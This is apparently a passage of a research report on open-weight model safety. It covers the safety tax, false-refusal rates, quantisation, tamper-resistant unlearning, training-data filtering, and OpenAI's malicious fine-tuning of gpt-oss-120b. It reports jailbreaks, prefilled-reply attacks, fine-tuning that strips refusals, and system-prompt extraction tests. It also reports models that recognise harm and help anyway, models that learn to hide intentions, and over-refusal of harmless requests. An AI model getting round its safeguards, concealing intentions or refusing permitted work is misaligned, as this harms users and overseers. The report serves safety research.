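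### What safety tuning costs in reasoning ability

Researchers call the capability a model loses to safety tuning the "safety tax." *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in a model's reasoning performance from before safety tuning to after, so the tax is zero if performance holds or improves. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines it as the performance that safety tuning will "inevitably" sacrifice, but the experiments don't support the claim that a loss is inevitable.

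*Safety Tax* (2025) reports the largest losses. Huang, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a reasoning model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 safety examples for five passes. One set of examples paired harmful questions with a short fixed thought and a refusal, and the other (SafeChain) included long reasoning.

| Version | Average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks | Harmful questions answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
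| Qwen 32B, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After tuning on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After tuning on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals made the model very safe but wiped out everything it had gained from reasoning training, and more.

This recipe probably overstates what a careful developer would lose, because the safety stage included no mathematics or science to keep those skills in use. In *FalseReject*, safety examples made up about a tenth of the training mix, and the rest was reasoning data. Adding them raised Llama 3 8B's rate of safe replies on one set of harmful prompts from 17% to 100%. Its score on school mathematics went from 81.4% to 82.5%, and its score on general knowledge didn't change. But those benchmarks are easier than the ones Huang and colleagues used, so a loss on very hard problems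 might not have shown up.

The source of the safety data matters too. Training on SafeChain lowered a distilled DeepSeek model's score on graduate-level science questions by only one percentage point, and Huang and colleagues suggested that this was because a related DeepSeek model had written the data. SafeChain also did less for safety on that model, cutting harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested the idea by rewriting safety examples to resemble the target model's own output. Average reasoning accuracy was 30.2% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning on the short refusals, and 21.2% higher in the same comparison on another dataset. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), the model writes its own safety examples. On Qwen3-0.6B, this gave better safety than a standard reinforcement-learning method, with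 comparable reasoning and much less training time.

Latif and colleagues used a different approach to cut VibeThinker-3B's unsafe outputs from 15.4% to 9.9%, and the model solved only one fewer of 200 mathematics problems. At each training step, they made 30 slightly altered copies of the model and scored each copy's replies to 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. They then moved the model's weights towards the better copies while pulling them back towards the original. The result comes from a single training run, and the same Claude model graded the replies in both training and testing.

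Their mathematics test also can't detect false refusals, since it gives a model no reason to refuse. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports false refusals for a distilled 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and two safety-tuned versions of it. The original refused 1.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts, and the tuned versions refused 41.2% and 36.4%. A developer that reports only reasoning scores after safety tuning may therefore miss a large increase in false refusals.

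### What reasoning training and distillation cost in safety

The table for s1.1-32B also shows that reasoning training made the model less safe. It more than tripled the share of harmful questions the model answered, although the training was not meant to teach anything harmful. Two other reasoning models built on the same Qwen model also got worse, answering 50.7% and 29.5% of harmful questions.

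Qwen3 allows a cleaner test of reasoning itself, because users can switch its reasoning on and off without changing the weights. Latif and colleagues found more unsafe final answers with reasoning on at all four sizes:

| Qwen3 model | Unsafe answers, reasoning off | Unsafe answers, reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

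The difference for the 8B model could be due to chance. If unsafe text in the reasoning counts too, the increase is 5 to 13 points and clear at every size. That text matters more in an open-weight model because the user can read all of it, while companies usually hide it in closed models.

*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) offers a partial explanation. After training on harmless reasoning problems, a model may correctly label a request as harmful in its reasoning and then help anyway, so the fault can't simply be that it has forgotten which requests are harmful.

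Reasoning can also make a model safer. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that it helped several models, including both gpt-oss models, resist stronger jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). Whether reasoning helps may depend on what the developer trained the model to reason about. OpenAI, for example, trained gpt-oss to reason about its safety policy. *FalseReject* supports this view, since Llama 3 8B became safe only once its training included reasoning about safe and unsafe interpretations of a request.

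Ordinary later training can undo some safety work too. Ai2 publishes OLMo 3 at each stage of training, so Latif and colleagues could track how often it gave unsafe answers. On one benchmark, the 7B instruction model gave unsafe answers 4.8% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 9.8% at the end of training. Preference training raised the rate, and the final reinforcement learning did not bring it back to the earlier level.

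Distillation is a particular concern for small models because developers often make them from larger ones. A small model trained on a larger model's answers to mathematics problems gets few examples of refusals. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* found that simple distillation for reasoning systematically weakened safety, whether reasoning was switched on or off. The distilled DeepSeek-R1 7B in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit is an extreme case, but it isn't clear evidence that distillation reduced safety, because DeepSeek built it on a mathematics base model that probably had little safety tuning.

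The same change can look like progress on another benchmark. *aiXamine* reports that distilled models tend to respond more and therefore do better on false refusals. A developer needs to measure both false refusals and harmful compliance to tell a better-calibrated model from one that has merely stopped refusing.

### Quantised copies

People often run four-bit copies made by someone other than the developer, and perhaps nobody has tested the copies' refusals. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared such copies of three small models with the originals.

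The four-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B was more cautious than the original, complying with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts compared with 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. The four-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B was less cautious than the original in another test, in which Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. The share of replies that continued into harmful content rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. The four-bit copy of Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test, and neither did the eight-bit copies of the three models.

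Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. Shuffling the rounding errors among the weights produced shifts in both directions that averaged close to zero, while reversing the errors reversed the effect. The direction of the shift therefore depends on the particular rounding errors. A popular format called Q4_K_M did not shift Llama or Qwen2.5, although another copy of Qwen2.5 with the same number of bits per weight did shift. An earlier audit that Kaya cites found that some low-bit formats changed refusal by up to 57 points, but Q4_K_M never changed it by more than 3.

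Compressing the key-value cache can do more damage. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), refusals collapsed at six bits per number in a Qwen model, at four bits in Mistral 7B, and only at two bits in Llama and Gemma models. Larger models could be compressed further before they failed. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model was still safe at four bits, but even Qwen2.5-72B failed at two. The Qwen model that failed at six bits also lost most of its ability to follow ordinary instructions, so a user would probably notice the problem.

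A developer can avoid part of this problem by safety-training the low-bit version it publishes, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Anyone who compresses the weights further has to test the result again.

### gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI published refusal scores for both sizes of gpt-oss. On its older test, both models gave acceptable replies at least 94% of the time in every category, so that test is little use for comparing them. The table gives the share of replies that broke OpenAI's policy on a harder test, which uses longer conversations that resemble real use.

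| Category | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.3% | 13.4% |
| Self-harm, user expresses intent | 5.0% | 10.7% |
| Threatening hate | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Advice on violent crime | 18.3% | 25.6% |
| Advice on non-violent crime | 30.8% | 34.4% |
| Extremism | 6.8% | 4.9% |
| Personal data | 11.2% | 7.9% |
| Average of all 11 categories | 11.8% | 15.2% |

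The smaller model does worse in eight of the 11 categories, though both models do better on average than OpenAI's closed o4-mini, which averages 17.4%. OpenAI evidently didn't make the refusal tuning lighter for models whose weights it was publishing. The two sizes score within two points of each other on known jailbreaks.

The larger and smaller models differ most when instructions conflict. OpenAI told the models, in the message that an app's developer controls, never to output a certain phrase, and then had a user try to extract it. The larger model withheld the phrase 90.9% of the time and the smaller one 66.1%. Such an instruction is the easiest safeguard for a deployer to add, but it works less well in the smaller model, which people are more likely to run without other safeguards.

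These results are consistent with the size effect Meta reported, but they don't confirm it because the two models also differ in training compute. The model card gives no false refusal rates, so the 20b model might be worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or OpenAI might have set it to refuse less.

### Leaving the choice to the deployer

Some developers deliberately do little safety tuning. When Mistral released its 7B instruction model in September 2023, it said the model had no moderation mechanisms. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B and Ai2's OLMo 7B refused least often among the models it compared, probably because their developers hadn't applied explicit safety tuning. Other developers publish the base model alongside the tuned one. Alibaba did this for most sizes of Qwen3, but not for the largest dense model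 or the largest mixture-of-experts model.

The case for leaving the choice to deployers is that they need different things. A company that trains a hate-speech filter needs examples of hate speech, and a security firm needs working attacks to test its clients' defences, but a children's tutor should refuse to produce either. One default can't suit all three, and a deployer that starts from a base model can train in the refusals it wants. Strict defaults also have a limited effect on determined users, because anyone with the weights can train refusals away.

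OpenAI tuned gpt-oss heavily for safety but put no direct training pressure on the model's visible reasoning, because a model under such pressure can learn to hide its intentions while still misbehaving. The reasoning may therefore contain text that breaks OpenAI's policy, and OpenAI tells deployers to filter it before showing it to users.

Companion classifiers, which check a model's requests or replies, let deployers adjust the balance between safety and usefulness. Meta compared the 405B model with and without Llama Guard 3. In English, checking both requests and replies cut violations by 86% but raised false refusals by 102%. Checking only replies cut violations by 75% and raised false refusals by 25%. If a model alone answered 100 of 1,000 harmful requests and refused 50 of 1,000 harmless ones, checking both would leave it answering 14 harmful requests and refusing 101 harmless ones.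 Checking only replies would leave it answering 25 harmful requests and refusing about 63 harmless ones. Deployers can also switch off individual hazard categories.

The usual reply is that many deployers add no safeguards. Latif and colleagues trained VibeThinker with a safety instruction but tested it without one, because users of open models can't be relied on to include it. They don't measure how many users leave it out, which would be hard to estimate because nobody can observe private copies. The argument is most convincing for small models. At 16 bits per weight, Llama Guard 3 takes about 16 GB, while a 3-billion-parameter model takes 6 GB. Few people will run a filter larger than the model it checks, although Meta later published a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard.

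Small models depend most on the safety tuning in their weights, and they are also the hardest to tune well. Their limited knowledge offsets some of the danger. On a test of short factual questions, gpt-oss-20b answered 6.7% correctly and gpt-oss-120b 16.8%, so the smaller model's advice on committing a difficult crime is more likely to be wrong. Limited knowledge does not protect someone who is thinking about suicide, because a harmful reply to that person requires no expertise.

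## Which safeguards survive once anyone can modify the model?

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report that a few dozen steps of further training are usually enough to undo safety tuning, so anyone can remove it with little computation once the weights are public. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples, and pretraining a large model can take hundreds of thousands of them. Filters and monitoring outside the weights are even easier to remove, because whoever runs the model can leave them out. A lasting safeguard therefore has to be in the weights.

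Safety tuning is easy to undo because it changes so little. It uses far fewer examples than pretraining and doesn't require the model to lose facts or skills it has already learned. A model can learn to refuse by changing only how it responds to requests it recognises as harmful, and later training can reverse that change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes safety tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath, a term it takes from Jain and colleagues.

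People can also weaken a model's safety tuning by accident. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) scored models' replies to harmful requests from 0 (no help) to 1 (specific, convincing help). Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 0.85 after deliberately harmful modification. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised its score, to an average of 0.35. A company that adapts a model to its own documents may therefore make it less likely to refuse harmful requests without noticing.

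Some researchers try to make refusals harder to train away, while others try to make sure the model lacks dangerous knowledge in the first place.

### Unlearning and training against tampering

Unlearning means further training that suppresses a finished model's knowledge of one subject. The usual point of comparison is RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024. It adjusts the weights to reduce

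‖h(x_hazard) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_other) − h₀(x_other)‖²

Here h(x) is the model's internal activity when it reads text x, and h₀(x) is the same activity in a frozen copy of the original model. The first term pushes the activity for hazardous text towards a random direction u, with c setting how far, so the model ends up processing that text as something close to noise. The second term keeps the activity for all other text as it was, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

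Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make such suppression last. Their method, TAR, starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. It makes a temporary copy, runs a short simulated attack on the copy, and measures how the attacked copy handles hazardous text. It then adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will achieve less. Over 750 rounds, the method reduces

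λ₁ × average[L_hazard(attack(θ))] + λ₂ × L_general(θ)

where θ stands for the weights. L_hazard is low when the attacked copy remains uncertain about hazardous text, and L_general is low when the model still handles ordinary text well. The choice of L_hazard turned out to matter a great deal. When the researchers rewarded the model for making the attacker's errors as large as possible, it learned to produce huge errors in the attacker's first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. Rewarding uncertainty instead held the attacker back throughout.

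They tested both methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons or hacking but not itself dangerous. Random guessing would get 25% of them right. The figures after tampering are averages over 24 to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

| Subject | No safeguard | RMU | RMU, after tampering | TAR | TAR, after tampering |
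| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

RMU performed very well before the model was modified, lowering general knowledge scores by at most 1.5 percentage points, but tampering restored 86% of the suppressed score in biology and 91% in chemistry. TAR resisted tampering much better but lowered general knowledge scores by 10.6 points on average. Tamirisa and colleagues also acknowledged that TAR was weaker against some kinds of fine-tuning that differed from its simulated attacks.

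A version of TAR for refusals did less well. After tampering, jailbreak prompts succeeded against it 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training, and its score for conversation fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

Two other groups later found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and damaged fluency and unrelated abilities. Hossain and colleagues tested a TAR model that its developers had published. Its worst score for harmful help was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but it got only about 18% on the academic test MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. Hossain and colleagues also applied TAR to three models themselves. It lowered the average harm score on one from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two. These results make TAR hard to recommend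 to a developer who wants people to use the model, though they don't directly contradict the WMDP results in the table, because they measure willingness to help with harmful requests.

### Filtering the training data: the Deep Ignorance study

If a model never learns something, an attacker has to teach it from scratch. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, varying which biology texts were in the training data.

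To build their filter, the researchers had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers related to biological threats, and kept the 6,178 terms that appeared mainly in such papers. A simple program then searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of them and stayed in the training data. The strict version of the filter discarded the rest. The milder version passed them to a second stage, a small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents, and discarded only those classified as hazardous.

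The researchers preferred to remove too much text rather than too little. In one test, the word list caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Building the two-stage filter and running it on all the training text took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

The researchers trained each model on 500 billion tokens of general text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality and more specialised text. They then measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP's biology questions. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original set, so they first removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model judged each answer without seeing the alternatives.

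| Filter in main stage | Filter in final stage | Hazard questions, multiple choice | Hazard questions, answers judged separately | General ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict | Strict | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict | Mild | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Mild | Mild | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

When the filtered models judged each answer separately, their accuracy was close to chance. They still beat chance on multiple choice, perhaps because seeing all the options lets a model rule some out. General ability hardly changed. The small gains in two rows are probably due to chance or to the text that replaced the discarded documents.

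The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the kind of papers they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as the best models with safeguards added after training. The comparison method was circuit breaking, which resembles RMU and scrambles a model's internal activity for hazardous text. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

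The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology in addition to filtering. They had another model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors and mixed the results into the final training stage. This didn't clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised scores on the hazard questions. The researchers suspect that the fake papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

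These results may not hold for commercial models. The 6.9-billion-parameter models were weaker than other open-weight models of their size and had not been trained to follow instructions. The hazard questions test recall of facts, but someone attempting real harm would also need practical skill. The researchers also ran the attacks themselves and point out that a better attack might recover more.

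### How well does filtering hold up elsewhere?

Two later studies used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes a filter that removes individual tokens, so a page on cheese-making can stay in the training data without its sentence about a disease. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered data predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Filtering tokens slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

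A model trained on filtered data can still learn to refuse. After the same refusal training, the model trained on data with medical tokens removed declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and other questions no more often. The model trained on filtered documents had trouble distinguishing medical questions from others and refused both.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. They filtered medical documents out of the training text, then used some of those documents in reverse. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step that made the medical text *less* probable. To measure durability, they counted how many tokens of medical research papers each model had to read before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. These are the results for models with about one billion parameters:

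| Safeguard | Tokens needed to undo it | Compared with document filtering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1× |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2× |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 20× |

The advantage of suppression grew with model size, from 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at a billion. Suppression had little effect on the model's predictions of general text, though it somewhat reduced the model's knowledge of biology. But even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining, and every safeguard in the study failed within the attack budget.

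These figures seem to conflict with Deep Ignorance, where filtering withstood 300 million tokens. Model size explains some of the gap, but the main reason is probably that the studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the text of medical papers, which depends partly on style and vocabulary that a model can pick up quickly without learning many facts. Deep Ignorance tested models on factual questions. When Glarou and Jaggi also tested medical questions, the model with suppression still did worse than the one with filtering alone at the end of a much longer attack. Neither of the later studies retested the Deep Ignorance models, so both results may be right about what they measured.

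The two studies also differ on how much harder document filtering is to undo than unlearning. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much text as undoing RMU, while undoing token filtering took 13 times as much. Developers shouldn't assume that every filter will give the tenfold advantage Deep Ignorance found. Casper and colleagues report that one implementation of filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss, and complain that developers often don't document how much text they removed.

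All these models are small by current standards. Rathi and Radford found that filtering reduced medical ability more in larger models, but they warn that the trend could reverse. A very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

### What filtering can't prevent

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked filtered models each question with and without the summary in the prompt. The models did well when they had the summary. A search tool could supply the same kind of text, so filtering protects least when the dangerous information is easy to find.

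Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the summaries, so the two safeguards complement each other. But every safeguard the researchers tried, including the combination, failed when they both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

It isn't clear how much this weakness matters in practice. If a search can find the information, a person could read it without the model's help. But human experts are better than novices at finding and interpreting technical material, and the same may be true of models. If so, a model that lacks the knowledge would be less useful to an attacker, even with a search engine, than one that has it. Casper and colleagues say they know of no direct test of this in large models.

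Filtering also suits some subjects better than others. Dangerous biology depends on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, and a model can write essays or software without them. Cybersecurity is much harder to separate, because finding a flaw in a program takes the same understanding of code whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it. A filter could remove descriptions of known attacks, but a model that programs well could probably work out many of them again. Removing enough code to prevent that would ruin the model for programming, its main commercial use. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open question.

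Tamirisa and colleagues used academic subjects to measure how much general ability the model lost under TAR, but left out the subjects closest to the one they were suppressing. TAR's good result on cybersecurity therefore doesn't show whether the model could still write and debug software.

When dangerous knowledge also has important legitimate uses, Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and vetted users a complete one. They found that a developer could add the missing material back with fairly little additional training, without training a second model from scratch. A company that publishes weights could release only the filtered version, but in cybersecurity that version might be too weak at programming to attract users.

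Filtering training data doesn't work well against bad behaviour either. Some models trained on text without insults and other toxic material were easier to manipulate than models that had seen it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because being rude or agreeing to a harmful request takes no specialised knowledge, so there is no small set of documents to remove. A model may also need to have seen toxic text to recognise it.

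### How to measure durability

Defence papers often report that a safeguard withstood thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. Casper and colleagues report that when other teams attack the same safeguards, the best ones last only several hundred training steps. Part of that gap may arise because one step can include 16 or more examples, but most of it probably comes from how researchers test their own safeguards.

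Researchers who develop a defence choose which attacks to test it against and with what settings. An attack may fail because the defence is strong or because the attack was badly configured. Tamirisa and colleagues were more thorough than most, and added new attacks whenever they found one that broke an early version of TAR. But they then improved the method until it survived those attacks, so the final results may overstate its strength, whereas an outside team has no reason to stop at attacks the defence can handle.

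Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to make such tests comparable. It runs nine kinds of modification on every model and searches for the most effective settings for each, usually with 40 attempts. It counts only attacks that leave the model with at least 90% of its original MMLU-Pro score. This excludes cases like an attack on Qwen3-8B that made the model very compliant but cut its score from 59% to 18%, which would leave it of little use to a criminal.

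All 21 models in the main test failed, including five with special defences, and each had a worst harm score above 0.74. Larger models were no safer in a smaller trial, where the same attack brought the harm score to 0.93 for Llama 3 70B Instruct and 0.83 for the 8B version.

The benchmark also shows how a weak test can make a defence look effective. The Booster defence cut Qwen3-8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately mild attack. Against a full-strength attack, all three models it was meant to protect scored at least 0.82 with every version of Booster.

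TamperBench's main experiments cover refusals, so they don't test filtering. A test of missing knowledge needs questions that a model can't answer by elimination, and it should include runs in which the model is given the relevant documents. It should also measure how much the defence harms other abilities, preferably those close to the ones it suppresses, where damage is most likely.

Step counts alone don't show how much protection a safeguard gives. The longest attacks in Deep Ignorance took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs, which many people could afford to rent. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. They think good training data would be harder to get. Creating the WMDP questions and accompanying papers cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble. Nobody has measured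 how much of such material an attacker would need.

Making a safeguard harder to remove also stops helping once removal costs as much as training a similar model from scratch, because an attacker could train one instead. The safeguards in these studies are very far from that limit.

### Problems the 2026 review leaves open

In their review, Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems. O'Brien and Casper also led the Deep Ignorance study, which may influence their favourable view of filtering, but in the list they criticise that work as much as any other.

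| Area | Unsolved problems |
| --- | --- |
| Training data | Which harms filtering can prevent; how to filter many languages, images and much larger datasets; whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless text |
| Training methods | Unlearning that lasts; planting false beliefs without side effects; stopping a model from using hazardous text it retrieves |
| Testing | Shared benchmarks; which modifications represent the worst case; how to find the strongest attacks cheaply; how to test thousands of models |
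| Staged release | Keeping part of a model secret; making such arrangements fast enough; whether special hardware or encryption could help |
| Tracing | Identifying a model, its ancestors and the changes people have made to it |

The most troubling question for filtering is whether models can work out dangerous knowledge from harmless text. Models can combine scattered clues from their training data into conclusions that no single document states. If they can do that with dangerous knowledge, they could still recover some of it even after a perfect filter removed every hazardous document, and the problem would probably get worse as models improve.

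Most studies test safeguards by fine-tuning the model. People also merge, prune and compress models, but researchers have not yet systematically tested tamper-resistant models against these changes.

Some proposals for staged release avoid the problem by withholding part of the model. A developer could let people download most of a model and keep a few layers on its own servers, which would preserve some control while it watched for misuse. The model would run more slowly because generating each token would require a round trip to those servers. It is also unclear how easily someone could reconstruct the missing layers. Research on splitting small models suggests that attackers have the advantage, and nobody has established how much harder reconstruction becomes with a large model.

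## How do developers test whether a model is safe enough to publish?

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, so a developer deciding whether to publish the weights needs to know what the model could do when it doesn't refuse. For years, reports on open-weight models mostly gave the share of harmful requests that a model refused. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this measures only the released version, while a determined attacker will use a modified one. They work at OpenAI, and before the company published gpt-oss in August 2025, they tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. They call this malicious fine-tuning, and gpt-oss is still the best-documented case of it.

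### OpenAI's two questions

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's set of rules for model abilities that could cause severe harm. It covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). A model counts as "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get without the model. OpenAI has committed to releasing such models only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, which is hard to do when anyone can modify the weights.

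OpenAI first confirmed that gpt-oss-120b, as released, was below its High capability threshold in biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement. It then asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High in biology or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. Only the second answer depends on what other companies have published by then. OpenAI didn't try fine-tuning for self-improvement, because the model was far below that threshold and a little more training seemed unlikely to close the gap.

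The imagined attacker was a skilled team with good training software, access to specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the ability to train a comparable model from scratch. Wallace and colleagues simulated this attacker using the reinforcement-learning system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. Few criminals have anything similar, so if OpenAI's researchers couldn't reach High, most attackers probably couldn't either.

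The developers rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without reducing its scores on general benchmarks. In a second modification, they also trained it to be better at biology or at hacking. They did not publish the modified weights or the details of the training.

### What fine-tuning achieved in biology

For biology, the researchers had the model practise on specialist problems while using a web browser. They then compared it with human experts on four tests. Most of the questions are harmless in themselves but cover steps where people trying to make a weapon tend to get stuck.

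| Test | What it measures | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-form questions | Knowledge of all stages of creating a biological threat | 20% | Above |
| Tacit knowledge | Things that people usually learn only by working in the field | 63% or 80% | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below |

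The released version scored about 0% on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them. That score would have greatly understated the risk, since the same model passed the expert level after the researchers trained it to stop refusing.

The model was still weak at working out why an experiment had failed, even after the researchers added training material aimed at that skill. TroubleshootingBench is the more convincing of the two tests of this skill. Scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves that aren't available online, so the model can't have read the answers or looked them up.

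Wallace and colleagues also compared the modified model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests. In OpenAI's model card, which covers the final version of gpt-oss instead of a near-final one, o3 scores highest on tacit knowledge as well. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, helped run four more tests, on which the modified model did about as well as o3 on average.

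Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a browser, which an attacker with far less money than OpenAI could also do. The expensive specialist training added less. OpenAI's result is therefore reassuring about how much a rich attacker could improve the model, but it also suggests that a poor one could achieve most of that improvement.

The researchers also checked whether filtering the pretraining data had helped. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss but not for its closed model o4-mini, which is about as capable in general. With refusals trained out of both, the two models did about equally well in biology. Halving the data evidently made little difference, though removing nearly all of it, as Deep Ignorance did, might still help.

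### What it achieved in cybersecurity

In a capture-the-flag challenge, a player tries to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 of these challenges, from high-school level upwards, and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. On that test, the trained model did slightly better than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and it scored three percentage points below o3.

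They also tested models on five simulated computer networks, where each model had to carry out an attack from start to finish. Every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints.

Cybersecurity training may have helped so little because the model's failures had little to do with cybersecurity. It misjudged how long commands would take, gave up on promising approaches and sometimes guessed the answer. The released model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, unlike in biology. The browser didn't help much either. The model left it unused in 74% of attempts and found something useful with it in only 4%.

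An attacker can also simply try again. To estimate how much that would help, the researchers fitted this equation for the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α is lower when repeated attempts tend to fail in the same way. If p were 10% and every attempt were independent (α = 1), the model would reach a 75% chance of success after about 13 attempts. With α at 0.5, it would need about 173. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts on the professional challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts unnoticed while searching a copy of a program for flaws, but would probably set off alarms on a live system.

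The cybersecurity results have become outdated faster than the biology results, because better general agents would overcome most of the failures without cybersecurity training. A developer releasing a model now couldn't rely on the gpt-oss tests to show that fine-tuning adds little.

### The comparison with other open models

To answer the second question, Wallace and colleagues compared the modified gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It was the strongest overall in biology, but mostly by small margins. It was clearly better only on TroubleshootingBench. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek on ProtocolQA and indistinguishable from all three on the long-form questions.

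The comparison was deliberately uneven. OpenAI fine-tuned its own model for harm and gave it a browser, but it used jailbreaks to get around the other models' refusals, without training them further. The other models could therefore do more than their scores indicate, which makes it less likely that gpt-oss was a real advance. A fairer comparison would have required fine-tuning all four models for harm, which the researchers lacked the capacity to do.

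OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, even after fine-tuning. OpenAI also concluded that the release was unlikely to advance open models' biological abilities significantly, and it published the weights on 5 August 2025. Wallace and colleagues say the results "contributed to" the decision, so OpenAI presumably considered other factors too, but it hasn't explained how it weighed them.

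### What METR reviewed

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine its method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers called most urgent.

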